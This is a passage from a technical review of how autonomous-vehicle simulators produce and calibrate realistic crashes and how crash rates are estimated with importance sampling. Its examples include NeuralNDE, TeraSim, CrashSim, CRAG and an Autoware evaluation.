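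Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how closely their drivers resemble people. One remedy is to combine self-play with imitation. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), Wang, Rahmani and colleagues trained a model to imitate recordings from Boston, then trained it further by self-play on maps of Singapore. The self-play used the same three rewards, plus a penalty for departing from the behaviour learned in Boston. The share of cars that reached their goals rose from 42% to over 90%, and the realism score rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. There was still a trade-off among the best versions of the model, as some succeeded more often and others drove more like people.

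### Should the collision rate be zero?

Many developers treat every simulated collision as a defect. CRAFT's rules mark all of them as faults, and Cornelisse and colleagues set 0% as the ideal for ordinary traffic. They reason that people in the recordings hardly ever crash, so a model that crashes is doing something it did not learn from the data. The numbers support this view, because if only one crash in thousands could be a realistic human error, an engineer who investigates a crash will nearly always find a fault in the simulator. Zero is also much closer to the human rate than 2.85% is.

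Several teams in the 2023 contest designed their entries to remove collisions. CAD simulated a scene, discarded the result if road users collided, and tried again up to a set limit. MTR+++ searched for a combination of paths that did not touch. Montali and colleagues accept that people prefer such results, but describe the practice as "trimming the tail of the distribution". Real traffic includes distracted drivers, and poor driving software should sometimes collide with realistic traffic. They also point out that a low collision rate is weak evidence of realism, because a simulation in which no cars move would have no collisions either.

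Discarding simulations after a crash is especially harmful in a safety test because it can hide crashes that the vehicle under test caused. Suppose the vehicle's software drives into the back of a queue in two of every 100 runs. If the simulator replaces each of those runs with a crash-free one, the measured crash rate is zero, as it would be for software that did this in 20 of every 100 runs. Even with simulated drivers that learned from real people, the result would be as uninformative as the zero accidents that Yan and colleagues recorded in SUMO.

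Most of today's simulated crashes are defects, as the developers say. But a simulator used to measure crash rates should aim for the human rate, rather than zero as they do, and its crashes should happen for the same reasons human crashes do. NeuralNDE, a simulator developed at the University of Michigan, works toward this by correcting its excess crashes while letting some through.

Short recordings of ordinary traffic don't contain enough information to set that rate. Montali and colleagues suggest collecting more crashes and near misses from real driving, or starting simulations from difficult positions. Starting from difficult positions would show how simulated drivers behave once they are in danger, but not how often people get into danger.

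## How can simulated crashes be made to match real ones?

Simulated drivers that learn from recordings crash thousands of times as often as real drivers, while those that follow fixed rules hardly ever crash. Researchers have tried removing most of the learned drivers' crashes, giving rule-based drivers human failings, and building simulated crashes from records of real ones. In *Simulating Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yan (2023) defines the goal as "statistical realism", meaning that simulated traffic should have the same statistics as real traffic, even for events as rare as crashes. Yan describes this as a new requirement for traffic simulators that arose because of autonomous vehicles.

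### Filtering a learned model's crashes

*Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) presented NeuralNDE, a simulator of a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Roadside sensors there record every vehicle's position and heading 2.5 times a second. The roundabout has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan, apparently among roundabouts, so the recordings include real crashes as well as ordinary driving.

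NeuralNDE moves the traffic forward in steps of 0.4 seconds:

1. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, receives the last two seconds of movement for up to 32 vehicles. It predicts a range of possible next positions for each one, and the simulator picks from that range at random.
2. A "conflict critic" checks whether any vehicles would overlap at the next step. If none would, they all move as planned.
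3. If two would overlap, the critic works out what type of crash it would be and lets it happen with a set probability.
4. If the critic rejects the crash, a "safety mapping network" changes the vehicles' movements so that they miss each other.

The range of positions is a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ. For each recorded value a, training tries to minimise

ln σ + (μ − a)²/(2σ²)

A wrong prediction adds less to the loss when the spread is wide, but the first term stops the network from making every spread wide. The network therefore learns where drivers are hard to predict. A single bell curve still poorly describes a driver who will either enter the roundabout or wait, because its peak can lie between the two. Yan and colleagues note that the network could output several curves instead.

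To limit the build-up of small errors, they also trained a second network to tell simulated movements from recorded ones, and trained the driver model to produce movements that the second network would classify as recorded. The crash rate was still too high. The safety mapping network lowered it by several orders of magnitude, so nearly all the crashes that the transformer would cause without that network are in excess of the real rate.

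The safety mapping network learned from a physical rule. When two vehicles are about to collide, an imaginary force pushes them apart, but only the part of the force along each vehicle's direction of travel counts, so one car brakes or the other speeds up. The rule isn't based on how people avoid crashes, and some of its corrections could be physically impossible. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² shortens its travel in 0.4 seconds by only 0.64 m, so a larger correction would need better brakes than real cars have. If the vehicle under test pulls out too late, a background car might therefore avoid a crash in the simulation by stopping faster than a real car could.

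### Setting the probabilities

The critic's probabilities come from a calibration in two stages. The first gives every type of crash the same acceptance probability, p. The researchers guess a value, run the simulation, measure its crash rate and adjust:

new p = old p × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate)

If a guess of 0.05 produces five times too many crashes, the next guess is 0.01. The adjustment repeats until the simulated crash rate is close to the real one.

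The second stage corrects the mix of crashes. For each type j,

p(j) = p × (real share of type j / simulated share of type j)

Suppose the overall acceptance probability is 0.01, and the simulator produces three types of crash in the wrong proportions. The figures are invented.

| Crash type | Simulated share | Real share | Acceptance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe | 50% | 20% | 0.01 × 20/50 = 0.004 |
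| Angle | 30% | 60% | 0.01 × 60/30 = 0.02 |
| Rear-end | 20% | 20% | 0.01 × 20/20 = 0.01 |

The average acceptance probability is 0.5 × 0.004 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.01, so the total number of crashes stays the same. Angle crashes contribute 0.006 of that 0.01, or 60%, as intended.

The formula can only change how often the critic accepts the crashes that the transformer predicts. If the transformer never predicts a head-on crash, no acceptance probability will produce one. The critic also uses the same acceptance probability for all crashes of one type, so it is as likely to accept a gentle sideswipe as a violent one.

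### Results at the Ann Arbor roundabout

NeuralNDE's calibration was designed to reproduce the real roundabout's crash rate and mix of crash types. Over about 15,000 simulated hours, its vehicles had 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per km, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ at the real roundabout. The mix of crash types also closely matched police reports from 2016 to 2020.

The researchers also compared simulated and real crashes on several measures that the critic's calibration did not target, including severity. They used conservation of momentum to calculate the sudden change in each car's speed, then converted this into a likely level of injury. The resulting distribution was close to the one in the police reports. The calibration did not set speeds directly, but fitting the crash types probably helped, since rear-end and angle crashes tend to happen at different speeds.

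The near misses are more informative. Yan and colleagues measured how often vehicles came within 10 m of each other, and the *post-encroachment time*, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. They divided the roundabout into 1.3 m squares and measured post-encroachment time for each one. Both simulated distributions closely matched the real ones.

This test is a useful check on the safety mapping network because the network turns most predicted crashes into near misses. If the network had moved cars apart in an obviously unnatural way, the simulation could have had too many very close encounters or too few. The test is less sensitive to the closest encounters, since a car at 8 m/s travels 3.2 m between recorded positions. It also isn't fully independent, because the transformer learned from traffic at the same roundabout.

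The simulated cars also had realistic speeds and distances in ordinary driving, and gave way at realistic distances from the traffic already in the roundabout. NeuralNDE did better than SUMO in all of these comparisons. The paper also shows three simulated crashes beside similar real ones: a driver who fails to yield, one who drifts into the next lane, and one who runs into a car waiting to enter. These examples show that the simulator can produce recognisable crashes, but three chosen cases can't show how many of its other crashes resemble real ones.

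### Giving rule-based drivers lapses of attention

Liu and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their simulator, TeraSim, is built on SUMO, and its drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model and a standard lane-changing rule. Both rules are meant for crash-free traffic, so the researchers added human error.

In the version from October 2026, at every step each vehicle has a probability p of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a time t. At 30 mph, a driver who ignores the car ahead for two seconds travels 27 m without reacting to it. The same mechanism can make a driver change lanes into another car or pull into a roundabout in front of one. An earlier version also describes drivers who overlook traffic lights and signs.

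Each kind of error i has its own probability, and each contributes to several types of crash. Liu and colleagues use a factor Iᵢ to scale the probability of each error up or down. If Aₖᵢ is the number of type-k crashes that error i currently causes, the predicted number after scaling is

R̂ₖ = Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ

They want this to be as close as possible to the real figure, Rₖ, for every type. A linear programme, a standard method for problems in which all the relationships are straight lines, finds the factors that

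minimise Σₖ tₖ

subject to −tₖ ≤ Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ − Rₖ ≤ tₖ for every crash type k,

and 0.5 < Iᵢ < 2 for every error i.

Here tₖ is the remaining gap for crash type k. Because Iᵢ is bounded, no error can more than double or fall by more than half in one round.

The following example uses invented figures, in crashes per 10 million miles. Overlooking a crossing car causes four angle crashes and one rear-end crash. Overlooking the car ahead causes five rear-end crashes. In this example, the real rates are 12 angle crashes and eight rear-end crashes.

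| | Factor for overlooking a crossing car | Factor for overlooking the car ahead | Angle crashes | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 4 | 6 |
| After round 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 8 | 8 |
| After round 2 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 12 | 8 |

Angle crashes need to triple, but the limit allows them only to double in the first round. The second round completes the increase, and the probability of overlooking the car ahead ends at its original value.

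The researchers rerun the simulation after each round of changes because the relationships are linear only over small changes. Larger changes break this linearity partly because many crashes require two mistakes. If a driver pulls out without looking, an attentive driver on the main road can still brake. Doubling the rate of inattention makes it about four times as likely that both drivers are inattentive at once.

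According to the earlier version of their paper, Liu and colleagues used Michigan's crash data to set the error probabilities, so that the simulated crash rate, crash types and locations would agree with it. The calibrated traffic had 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in the Michigan data. They say this confirms the simulator's fidelity, and they later tested Autoware in a version of this traffic. The small gap shows that the calibration worked, but it would have been just as small if they had chosen the wrong errors.

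Simulating only inattention may not be enough. Liu and colleagues cite research that attributes about 41% of crashes to recognition failures, such as inattention, 33% to poor decisions, 11% to poor control of the car and 7% to sleep. Making a simulated driver ignore a neighbour models recognition failures well. It does not suit a driver who sees an oncoming car and wrongly decides there is time to turn, because that driver is watching and may brake on realising the mistake. If inattention is the only error in the simulator, calibration will increase it until it also accounts for the crashes that bad decisions cause. The total number of crashes would then be right, but too many background drivers would fail to react at all in the last second, leaving the vehicle under test to avoid the crash alone.

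### Building crashes from records of real ones

Crash records should contain the information that ordinary driving data lack, but there are few detailed ones. *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out that police databases hold millions of crashes but little about the seconds before them. SHRP2, a large American study that recorded people's everyday driving in detail, captured only one to two thousand crashes, most of them minor.

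*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes CrashSim, a system that is meant to produce more crash scenarios from a small number of crashes. It keeps a library of reconstructed SHRP2 crashes and near-crashes, sorted into 16 types from a classification by the US road safety agency. It adapts these to ordinary scenes from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded urban drives of 20 seconds each.

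First, GPT-4o, a model that processes both images and text, uses an overhead view of a scene to pick a car that could plausibly get into a conflict with the recording car. CrashSim then searches its library for a real event whose first two seconds of movement are similar, and uses the next six seconds as a guide. Starting from the chosen car's position, it copies the distance travelled and the change of direction in each half-second, rather than the original path, which might run through a building in the new scene.

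A diffusion model trained on ordinary nuScenes driving then generates the traffic by correcting random noise in many small steps. During the last few steps, CrashSim pushes the traffic towards the borrowed movement, a collision, a plausible route, and the timing of the real driver's reactions, and away from paths that leave the road.

Peng and colleagues divide a crash into four stages, in which a driver forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk, responds to the emergency and collides. They detect each stage with simple rules based on braking, distance and closing speed. This lets them check whether simulated drivers try to avoid the crash, as most real drivers do. In two earlier generators, Strive and LD-scene, the other car usually kept accelerating into the conflict.

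| | Share of the sequence spent on an emergency response |
|---|---|
| Real crashes | 32% |
| CrashSim | 22% |
| CrashSim without the crash library | 12% |

The library therefore closes half of the gap, which is good evidence that real crash records add something that ordinary driving data lack, though CrashSim's drivers still react less than people do.

The mix of crash types also came close to the real one. Peng and colleagues measured the difference with total variation distance, which is the share of crashes that would have to move to another category for the two mixes to agree. It was 0.093 for CrashSim and 0.281 without the step in which GPT-4o interprets the scene. Part of the match comes from GPT-4o's instructions, which include the real crash statistics. Lane-change crashes are still too common, because nuScenes has many scenes with cars side by side.

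The researchers used CrashSim to create nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and ran five planners on it. The planners' scores differed much more than on the original nuScenes scenes, which makes the set useful for comparing planners. It can't provide a crash rate, because CrashSim tries to generate a collision in every scene. The scenes are also fixed before the test and built around the recording car's path, so, as in replay, other traffic doesn't react when a planner takes a different path. Peng and colleagues list more reactive traffic as future work.

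### A generator without real crashes

*Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CRAG, a generator that can be directed towards a particular type of crash. Its crash data are synthetic, although the title refers to human crash data. For a one-way road, the researchers took recordings of German motorway traffic and combined cars that had passed the same place at different times. For example, if one driver changed lanes into an empty space and another car occupied that space a minute later, combining the two produces a sideswipe. For a junction, they ran a learned traffic model until its vehicles collided. They collected 7,000 examples each of front impacts, left sideswipes and right sideswipes for both settings.

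CRAG describes each example with seven numbers, covering the two vehicles' relative position, direction and speed. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, reduces these to five. The three types are much easier to separate in this compressed form. When an algorithm sorts the compressed examples into three groups, 99% belong to their group's main type, compared with 58% when it uses the original numbers.

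During a test, a separate model drives the background vehicles normally. When one of them gets close to the vehicle under test, CRAG makes up to 30 small changes to that model's weights, each meant to move the predicted positions closer to the chosen type of crash. CRAG keeps the changes small to try to keep the driving plausible. The baseline in the table instead picks whichever of the model's ordinary predictions is closest to the chosen crash. The figures for the one-way road come from 1,000 runs per method for each crash type.

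| Requested crash | Any collision, baseline | Any collision, CRAG | Requested collision, baseline | Requested collision, CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way road, left sideswipe | 1.7% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 14.7% |
| One-way road, right sideswipe | 2.9% | 15.0% | 0.7% | 11.0% |
| One-way road, front impact | 4.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Junction, left sideswipe | 5.2% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Junction, right sideswipe | 4.6% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
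| Junction, front impact | 5.6% | 19.3% | 1.2% | 3.5% |

CRAG is good at producing sideswipes, but it is poor at producing front impacts on request on the one-way road. Fewer than one in ten of the collisions there were of the requested type, and the baseline produced more front impacts.

Lu and colleagues also report that the vehicles' final positions resemble those in the crash data, and conclude that CRAG preserves "fidelity to real-world risky behaviors". The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the crash data was also artificial and came from mismatched recordings and another simulator. In the motorway examples, the two drivers were never on the road together, so neither made a mistake or tried to avoid the other. CRAG may be a practical way to use real crash records once they are available, and the researchers say they plan to work with realistic accident data.

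### Fitted and independent evidence

If researchers tune a simulator to match a crash statistic, the match is much weaker evidence that the simulator is realistic than a match they did not tune for. For example, a simulator whose cars never crash on their own could match Michigan's crash rate exactly by picking two cars at random three times per million miles and steering them into each other. Even if it also had the right mix of crash types, it would contain no information about how people drive.

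NeuralNDE's calibration has one adjustable probability for each type of crash, so its simulated crashes are almost guaranteed to match real ones in rate and type, as long as the transformer produces every type often enough. Evidence that the simulator is realistic therefore has to come from something other than this match.

| System | Matches that the design aims for | Other comparisons with real data |
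|---|---|---|
| NeuralNDE | crash rate, crash types | severity, close distances, post-encroachment times |
| TeraSim | crash rate, crash types, crash locations | none reported |
| CrashSim | crash types, timing of drivers' reactions | which part of the car is hit |
| CRAG | final positions in synthetic crashes | none reported |

By this standard, NeuralNDE has the best support. TeraSim's traffic varies in density, speed and waiting times at lights, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no real data to compare these with. CrashSim's results for reactions are more persuasive than a fitted crash rate, because the researchers also measured how the results changed without the library. But the guidance copies the timing of real reactions, so the match doesn't show that CrashSim could predict how drivers react in crashes outside its library.

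Li and colleagues argue that even independent evidence about near misses is a poor guide to absolute risk, though it reliably ranks dangerous situations. Many encounters in which two cars are less than 1.5 seconds from colliding end safely, and the relationship between near misses and crashes varies from place to place. A simulator could therefore produce the right number of near misses even if its drivers were too good or too bad at keeping them from becoming crashes. NeuralNDE is vulnerable to this problem because it uses a calibrated probability to determine which encounters become crashes.

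The real figures are uncertain too. Li and colleagues say police reports miss 30–40% of minor or non-injury crashes. About 81% of Michigan's reported crashes in 2021 damaged only property. If the state's reports miss the same proportion of property-damage crashes, the true rate is between 4.0 and 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile. TeraSim's rate differs from the official one by 0.07 × 10⁻⁶, which is much less than this possible undercount.

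### Does a crash admitted by chance have a human cause?

NeuralNDE's critic checks only one step ahead, so it determines whether a crash will happen 0.4 seconds before impact. A real crash usually starts earlier, when a driver looks away or misjudges a gap. The critic doesn't supply that cause, so any such cause has to be in the movements the transformer has already produced.

Some predicted crashes may start with a human-like mistake, because the transformer learned from people who entered the roundabout too late or cut across a lane. Others start with a random draw that puts a car a metre too far to the left. The critic can't distinguish the two, because it uses only the type of crash. Suppose one predicted sideswipe in 100 starts with a human-like mistake and the other 99 start with a modelling error. The critic accepts both kinds with the same probability, so calibration removes excess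 sideswipes but leaves the ratio at one to 99.

The cause of a crash matters because the vehicle under test may be able to detect it beforehand. A driver who isn't going to yield often approaches too fast, and good software can respond by slowing down. If the other car behaves normally until the final step, no software could do much. Even with no delay, braking at 8 m/s² for 0.4 seconds reduces speed by only 3.2 m/s (7 mph). Such crashes would raise the measured crash rates of both careful and careless software and hide part of the difference between them.

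TeraSim does better here. Its crashes start when a driver stops paying attention to a particular car for a while, so an engineer can trace a collision back to its cause, and the vehicle under test has some time to notice the danger. But it covers only a narrow range of causes. Li and colleagues criticize simulators in general for this, arguing that driver models with random disturbances don't cover the full range of human error. In an emergency, for example, some people brake, some swerve and some freeze. Li and colleagues also warn that simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently. Dangerous combinations, such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility, therefore don't occur realistically or at a rate that testers can control.

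Yan and colleagues chose to look one step ahead for simplicity. The transformer already predicts two seconds, so a critic could examine the whole approach to a crash and favour crashes that begin like recorded ones. They also have recordings of real crashes at the roundabout, so researchers could test the simulated crashes directly by applying CrashSim's rules for detecting awareness and emergency braking to the real crashes and to a large sample of NeuralNDE's. If the simulated drivers reacted as early and as hard as the real ones, that would be much better evidence that the simulated crashes have a human cause than a correct crash total would be.

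### How far does one site's data carry?

NeuralNDE's acceptance probabilities correct for how often one transformer produces crashes at one roundabout, and there is no reason to expect that frequency to be the same elsewhere. The real crash rate that a simulator must match also varies by location. The roundabout's rate is equivalent to 1.95 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per mile, about 65 times the Michigan average, partly because cars in a roundabout are in conflict with others for most of the short distance they travel.

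Yan and colleagues tested NeuralNDE at a second roundabout, in Germany, but only for normal driving. They also built a small road network with a junction and a roundabout, where learned drivers control the two busy areas and rule-based drivers control the roads between them. The simulation reproduced the speeds, distances and near misses in its reference data, but that data came from the traffic simulator SUMO. The experiment therefore shows that the parts can work together, but provides little evidence about crashes in a real town. The simulation would also produce few or no crashes on the connecting roads, because the drivers there follow rules meant to prevent them.

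TeraSim covers a larger area by combining data from several places. Its crash rate comes from all of Michigan, its mix of crashes from Ann Arbor, and its driving style partly from Waymo's recordings. It simulates the roads of Mcity, a closed test track with no public crash record to compare with. The state average includes motorways, night driving and snow, while Liu and colleagues tested Autoware for city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and dry weather. Nobody knows the human crash rate for Mcity's roads in those conditions, so the target of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ is more a convenient choice than a measurement.

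A better test would be to calibrate a simulator in one place and use it, unchanged, to predict crashes in another. The test could also be run at the same roundabout under different traffic conditions. Yan and colleagues suggest that NeuralNDE could estimate how safe a road is at different levels of traffic. They could set the acceptance probabilities using crashes from quiet hours, then simulate rush hour and compare the result with rush-hour crash reports. A match would be convincing because the simulator could have been wrong.

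## How can a crash rate be measured when crashes are so rare?

Crashes become rarer as simulated traffic becomes more realistic. A test vehicle that drives as safely as Michigan's drivers will crash only about once in 333,000 simulated miles. Testers must either simulate very many miles or find a way to observe more crashes without distorting the measured crash rate.

### The cost of counting crashes

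Plain Monte Carlo sampling counts crashes as they come. If the crashes are independent of each other, the random error in a count of m crashes is about √m, so the relative standard error of the crash rate is

√m / m = 1/√m

With 100 crashes, the standard error is 10% of the estimated crash rate, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% either side of the estimate. At the Michigan rate, it takes about 33 million miles of driving to observe 100 crashes, and halving the error takes four times as many miles.

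Comparing a vehicle with human drivers can take even longer. A vehicle that is 20% safer than human drivers typically has to drive about 26 million miles before the confidence interval for its crash rate excludes the human rate, and one that is 10% safer has to drive about 115 million. Fatal crashes are rarer still, at roughly one per 100 million miles, so observing 100 of them would take about 10 billion miles. Developers may also have to repeat the test whenever they change the software.

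Whether simulating 33 million miles is practical depends on who is testing. Waymo could do it within an hour at the pace it reports. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware for about 3,500 laps of Mcity, which took around 936 hours on rented cloud servers. If each lap was a mile long, 33 million miles would take them about 1,000 years at that rate.

### Making dangerous events more frequent

With importance sampling, each crash in the deliberately dangerous test traffic counts as only a fraction of a crash. Let P(x) be the probability of a run x in the base traffic, meaning the simulated traffic before any changes, and q(x) its probability in the altered test traffic. Each run has a weight

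W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

and the estimate from n runs in the test traffic is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) × I(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the vehicle under test crashes in run i and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is right on average because a run that is 3,000 times too frequent has a weight of 1/3,000, so q cancels out.

Suppose another driver makes a dangerous cut-in once in every 100,000 encounters, and one cut-in in ten causes a crash. The true crash rate is then 10⁻⁶ per encounter. The table shows what a tester can expect from 10,000 encounters with and without importance sampling.

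| | Base traffic | Cut-ins 3,000 times as frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cut-in | 0.00001 | 0.03 |
| Expected cut-ins | 0.1 | 300 |
| Expected crashes | 0.01 | 30 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/3,000 |

The estimated rate is 30 / (10,000 × 3,000) = 10⁻⁶, which matches the true rate, and its standard error is about 18%. Plain sampling would need 30 million encounters to produce 30 crashes.

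Even with weighting, a collision-free simulator can't be used to measure a crash rate. If a crash has zero probability in the base traffic, its weight is 0/q = 0, however often a tester makes it happen.

The test traffic must also be able to produce every crash that could happen in the base traffic. In *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022) prove that their estimate is unbiased if q is above zero for every run that could happen in the base traffic and end in a crash. If the altered traffic never includes one of those runs, the estimate will be too low however long the test lasts.

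### Changing one vehicle at a time

In the example, only one event changes. Real traffic involves many vehicles that make decisions many times a second, and changing all of their behaviour at once makes the weights useless. Suppose ten vehicles each make ten decisions a second for ten seconds. The weight of the run is then a product of 1,000 ratios. Even if every ratio is only slightly different from 1, say 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, a typical run has 500 of each, and its weight is

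(1.1 × 0.9)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

The average weight is still 1, so a few runs with enormous weights must offset all the tiny weights. The estimate then depends on whether the test happens to include one of those runs.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) propose a solution in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. In their *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*, most vehicles drive normally most of the time, and only a selected vehicle at a selected moment becomes more dangerous. Each unchanged decision has a ratio of exactly 1, so it does not affect the weight. Feng and colleagues argue that this suits road traffic because few crashes involve many vehicles. In the United States in 2018, about 91.5% of fatal traffic injuries occurred in crashes with only one or two vehicles.

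The test of Autoware used this method. At each step, the simulator does the following:

1. For every background vehicle, it takes the probability P(u) of each possible next action u in the base traffic.
2. It estimates how likely each action is to cause a crash with the vehicle under test.
3. It multiplies the two numbers to get the action's criticality, V(u), and adds up the criticalities of all the vehicle's actions to get C.
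4. It picks the vehicle with the highest C, called the principal other vehicle, and makes that vehicle's dangerous actions more likely. If C is zero for every vehicle, nothing changes.
5. It draws everyone's next action and multiplies the run's weight by the ratio of the old probability to the new one.

An action therefore has a high criticality only if it is both dangerous and reasonably likely. The following figures are invented.

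| Next action | Probability in base traffic | Probability of a crash | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.9989 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Cut in | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

Cutting in is only a tenth as likely as hard braking, but it has three times the criticality. For this driver, C is 0.00004.

The vehicle under test is a black box, so the simulator can't predict exactly how it will react. For the second step, the simulator uses a *surrogate model*, a stand-in whose reactions are known. Liu and colleagues used a model of human driving to stand in for Autoware.

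### What does the factor of 3,000 do?

The October 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues gives the new probability of an action as

q(u) = ε × V(u) / C, with ε = 3,000

The formula can't be right as printed, because the values of V(u)/C add up to 1, so the probabilities would add up to 3,000. In the example, the probability of cutting in would be 2,250 and the probability of carrying on would be zero. The paper describes the formula as a weighted average of the original and dangerous behaviours, but the original behaviour does not appear in it, and a weighted average would need an ε between 0 and 1.

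The 2025 version prints the same formula, but its section on simulation settings describes a method that works, which is probably what the simulator used. Liu and colleagues multiply the base probability of each predicted type of collision by 3,000, capping the result at 0.1 at junctions and 0.01 elsewhere. If the cut-in in the example happened at a junction, multiplying its probability of 0.0001 by 3,000 would exceed the cap, so the probability would rise only to 0.1, a factor of 1,000. The weight has to use the factor actually applied, so this cut-in gets a weight of 1/1,000, not 1/3,000.

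Liu and colleagues introduced the limits to get a balanced mix of crashes, since most real collisions happen at junctions and fewer than 10% at roundabouts. The limits also keep the weights from growing too much. Each time the driver in the example could cut in but doesn't, the run's weight rises, because raising the cut-in probability made not cutting in less likely. With a cut-in probability of 0.1, the weight rises by a factor of 0.9999/0.9 ≈ 1.11 each time, or a factor of about 8 after 20 such moments. Without the limit, the probability would be 0.3, and the weight would rise by a factor of 1.43 each time, or about 1,250 after 20. A crash caused by a cut-in at the first opportunity would then count as 1/3,000 of a crash, while one caused by the same cut-in 20 moments later would count as about 0.4.

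### Dense reinforcement learning

After the 2021 method and before the Autoware test, the Michigan group tried training a neural network to decide when a background vehicle should do something dangerous. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes this work. The group first had to solve a training problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains on every step of every run, but in nearly all of those steps nothing dangerous is close to happening. These uneventful steps add random noise to the training and almost no information about crashes.

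*Dense reinforcement learning* removes those steps. It keeps only the moments at which a crash is possible within, say, the next second, and joins them directly together. The network then learns only from decisions that could have influenced the outcome of the run. Feng and colleagues tested the idea by training a network to control the eight cars nearest to the vehicle under test and cause as many crashes as possible. The method discarded 80.5% of runs entirely and 99.3% of all steps. The network learned to cause more crashes, while an otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

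Causing as many crashes as possible is not the same as measuring a crash rate, so the network for the actual tests had a different reward. A run without a crash earns 0, and a run with a crash earns

−W(x) × W_b(x)

where W is the run's weight under the behaviour that the network is learning, and W_b is its weight under the behaviour that collected the training data. Crashes with large weights are the ones that make an estimate unstable, and this reward penalises them most. The network does best by making the likeliest kinds of crash frequent in the test, so that each one has a small weight.

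Feng and colleagues also found that the network should not collect its own training data. When it did, crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the final test underestimated the vehicle's crash rate. They therefore collected the data with a behaviour that did not change as the network learned.

The comparison of trained and base traffic used 400 m runs on a two-lane highway, repeated until the margin of error fell to 30% of the estimate.

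| | Base traffic | Trained test traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per run, before weighting | 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.21 × 10⁻³ |
| Runs needed | 190 million | 91,000 |

The test therefore needed about 2,100 times fewer runs. Feng and colleagues report that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster across all their experiments. Testing is also much cheaper because vehicles encounter more rare events in less time, according to Michigan Engineering (2023), the engineering school's news site.

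Crashes became about 20,000 times as frequent, but the amount of testing needed fell only by a factor of about 2,000. The figures imply that it took around 290 weighted crashes to match the precision of 30 ordinary ones, because the weights vary so much that a few crashes dominate the estimate while many hardly affect it. A raw count of simulated crashes can therefore make a test look more precise than it is.

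This experiment is good evidence that the weighting works, because Feng and colleagues also ran more than 200 million tests in the base traffic and got the same crash rate. They tested a second driving model in the same test traffic, without retraining the network, and again got an accurate rate about 1,000 times faster. The later test of Autoware seems to have computed criticality directly, as in the 2021 approach, rather than using a trained network to identify the dangerous moments.

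### How Autoware performed

Liu and colleagues gave Autoware two tests. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test for people and covers 14 situations, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping into the road. The Driving Intelligence Test uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate.

For the competency test, they sorted possible cases by how hard the vehicle would have to brake, accelerate or swerve to avoid a collision. They left out cases that needed almost no reaction and those that no vehicle could survive. This gave 783 cases, which they ran three times each. A single collision in any run meant failing that competency. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 and failed these eight:

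| Situation | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| An oncoming car drifts into Autoware's lane | 71% |
| Another car turns left in front of Autoware | 56% |
| A car joins a roundabout in front of Autoware | 46% |
| Autoware turns right | 32% |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 7% |
| Another car turns right in front of Autoware | 3% |
| Autoware turns left across traffic | 3% |

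The six it passed involved responding to a car cutting in, following a car, responding to a car drifting over from the next lane, stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, passing a stopped car that partly blocked the lane, and obeying a traffic light. It was too cautious in several of these. For example, it overreacted to about 81% of cut-ins.

Some of the collisions had simple causes. In one case from the 2025 version, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 m ahead. Liu and colleagues rated the situation low-risk, but Autoware braked late and never harder than 2.5 m/s². In another case, Autoware reacted within a second to a car turning left in front of it, but braked at no more than 3 m/s² when it needed over 4.3 m/s².

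The 2025 version also reports six passes, but not the same six. In that version, Autoware failed with cars that cut in or drifted over from the next lane, and passed when joining a roundabout or turning left across traffic. Liu and colleagues changed some of the cases between the two versions. The left turn had 53 cases in 2025, all without a collision, and 91 in 2026. A pass therefore means only that Autoware avoided collisions in the cases they chose.

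To estimate the crash rate, the test had Autoware drive laps of the route around Mcity, which includes traffic lights, roundabouts and a main road. Each lap started with different traffic and ended when Autoware crashed or completed the route. Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The crashes included head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end collisions. Because the test bypassed perception, the estimate excludes crashes that perception failures would have caused.

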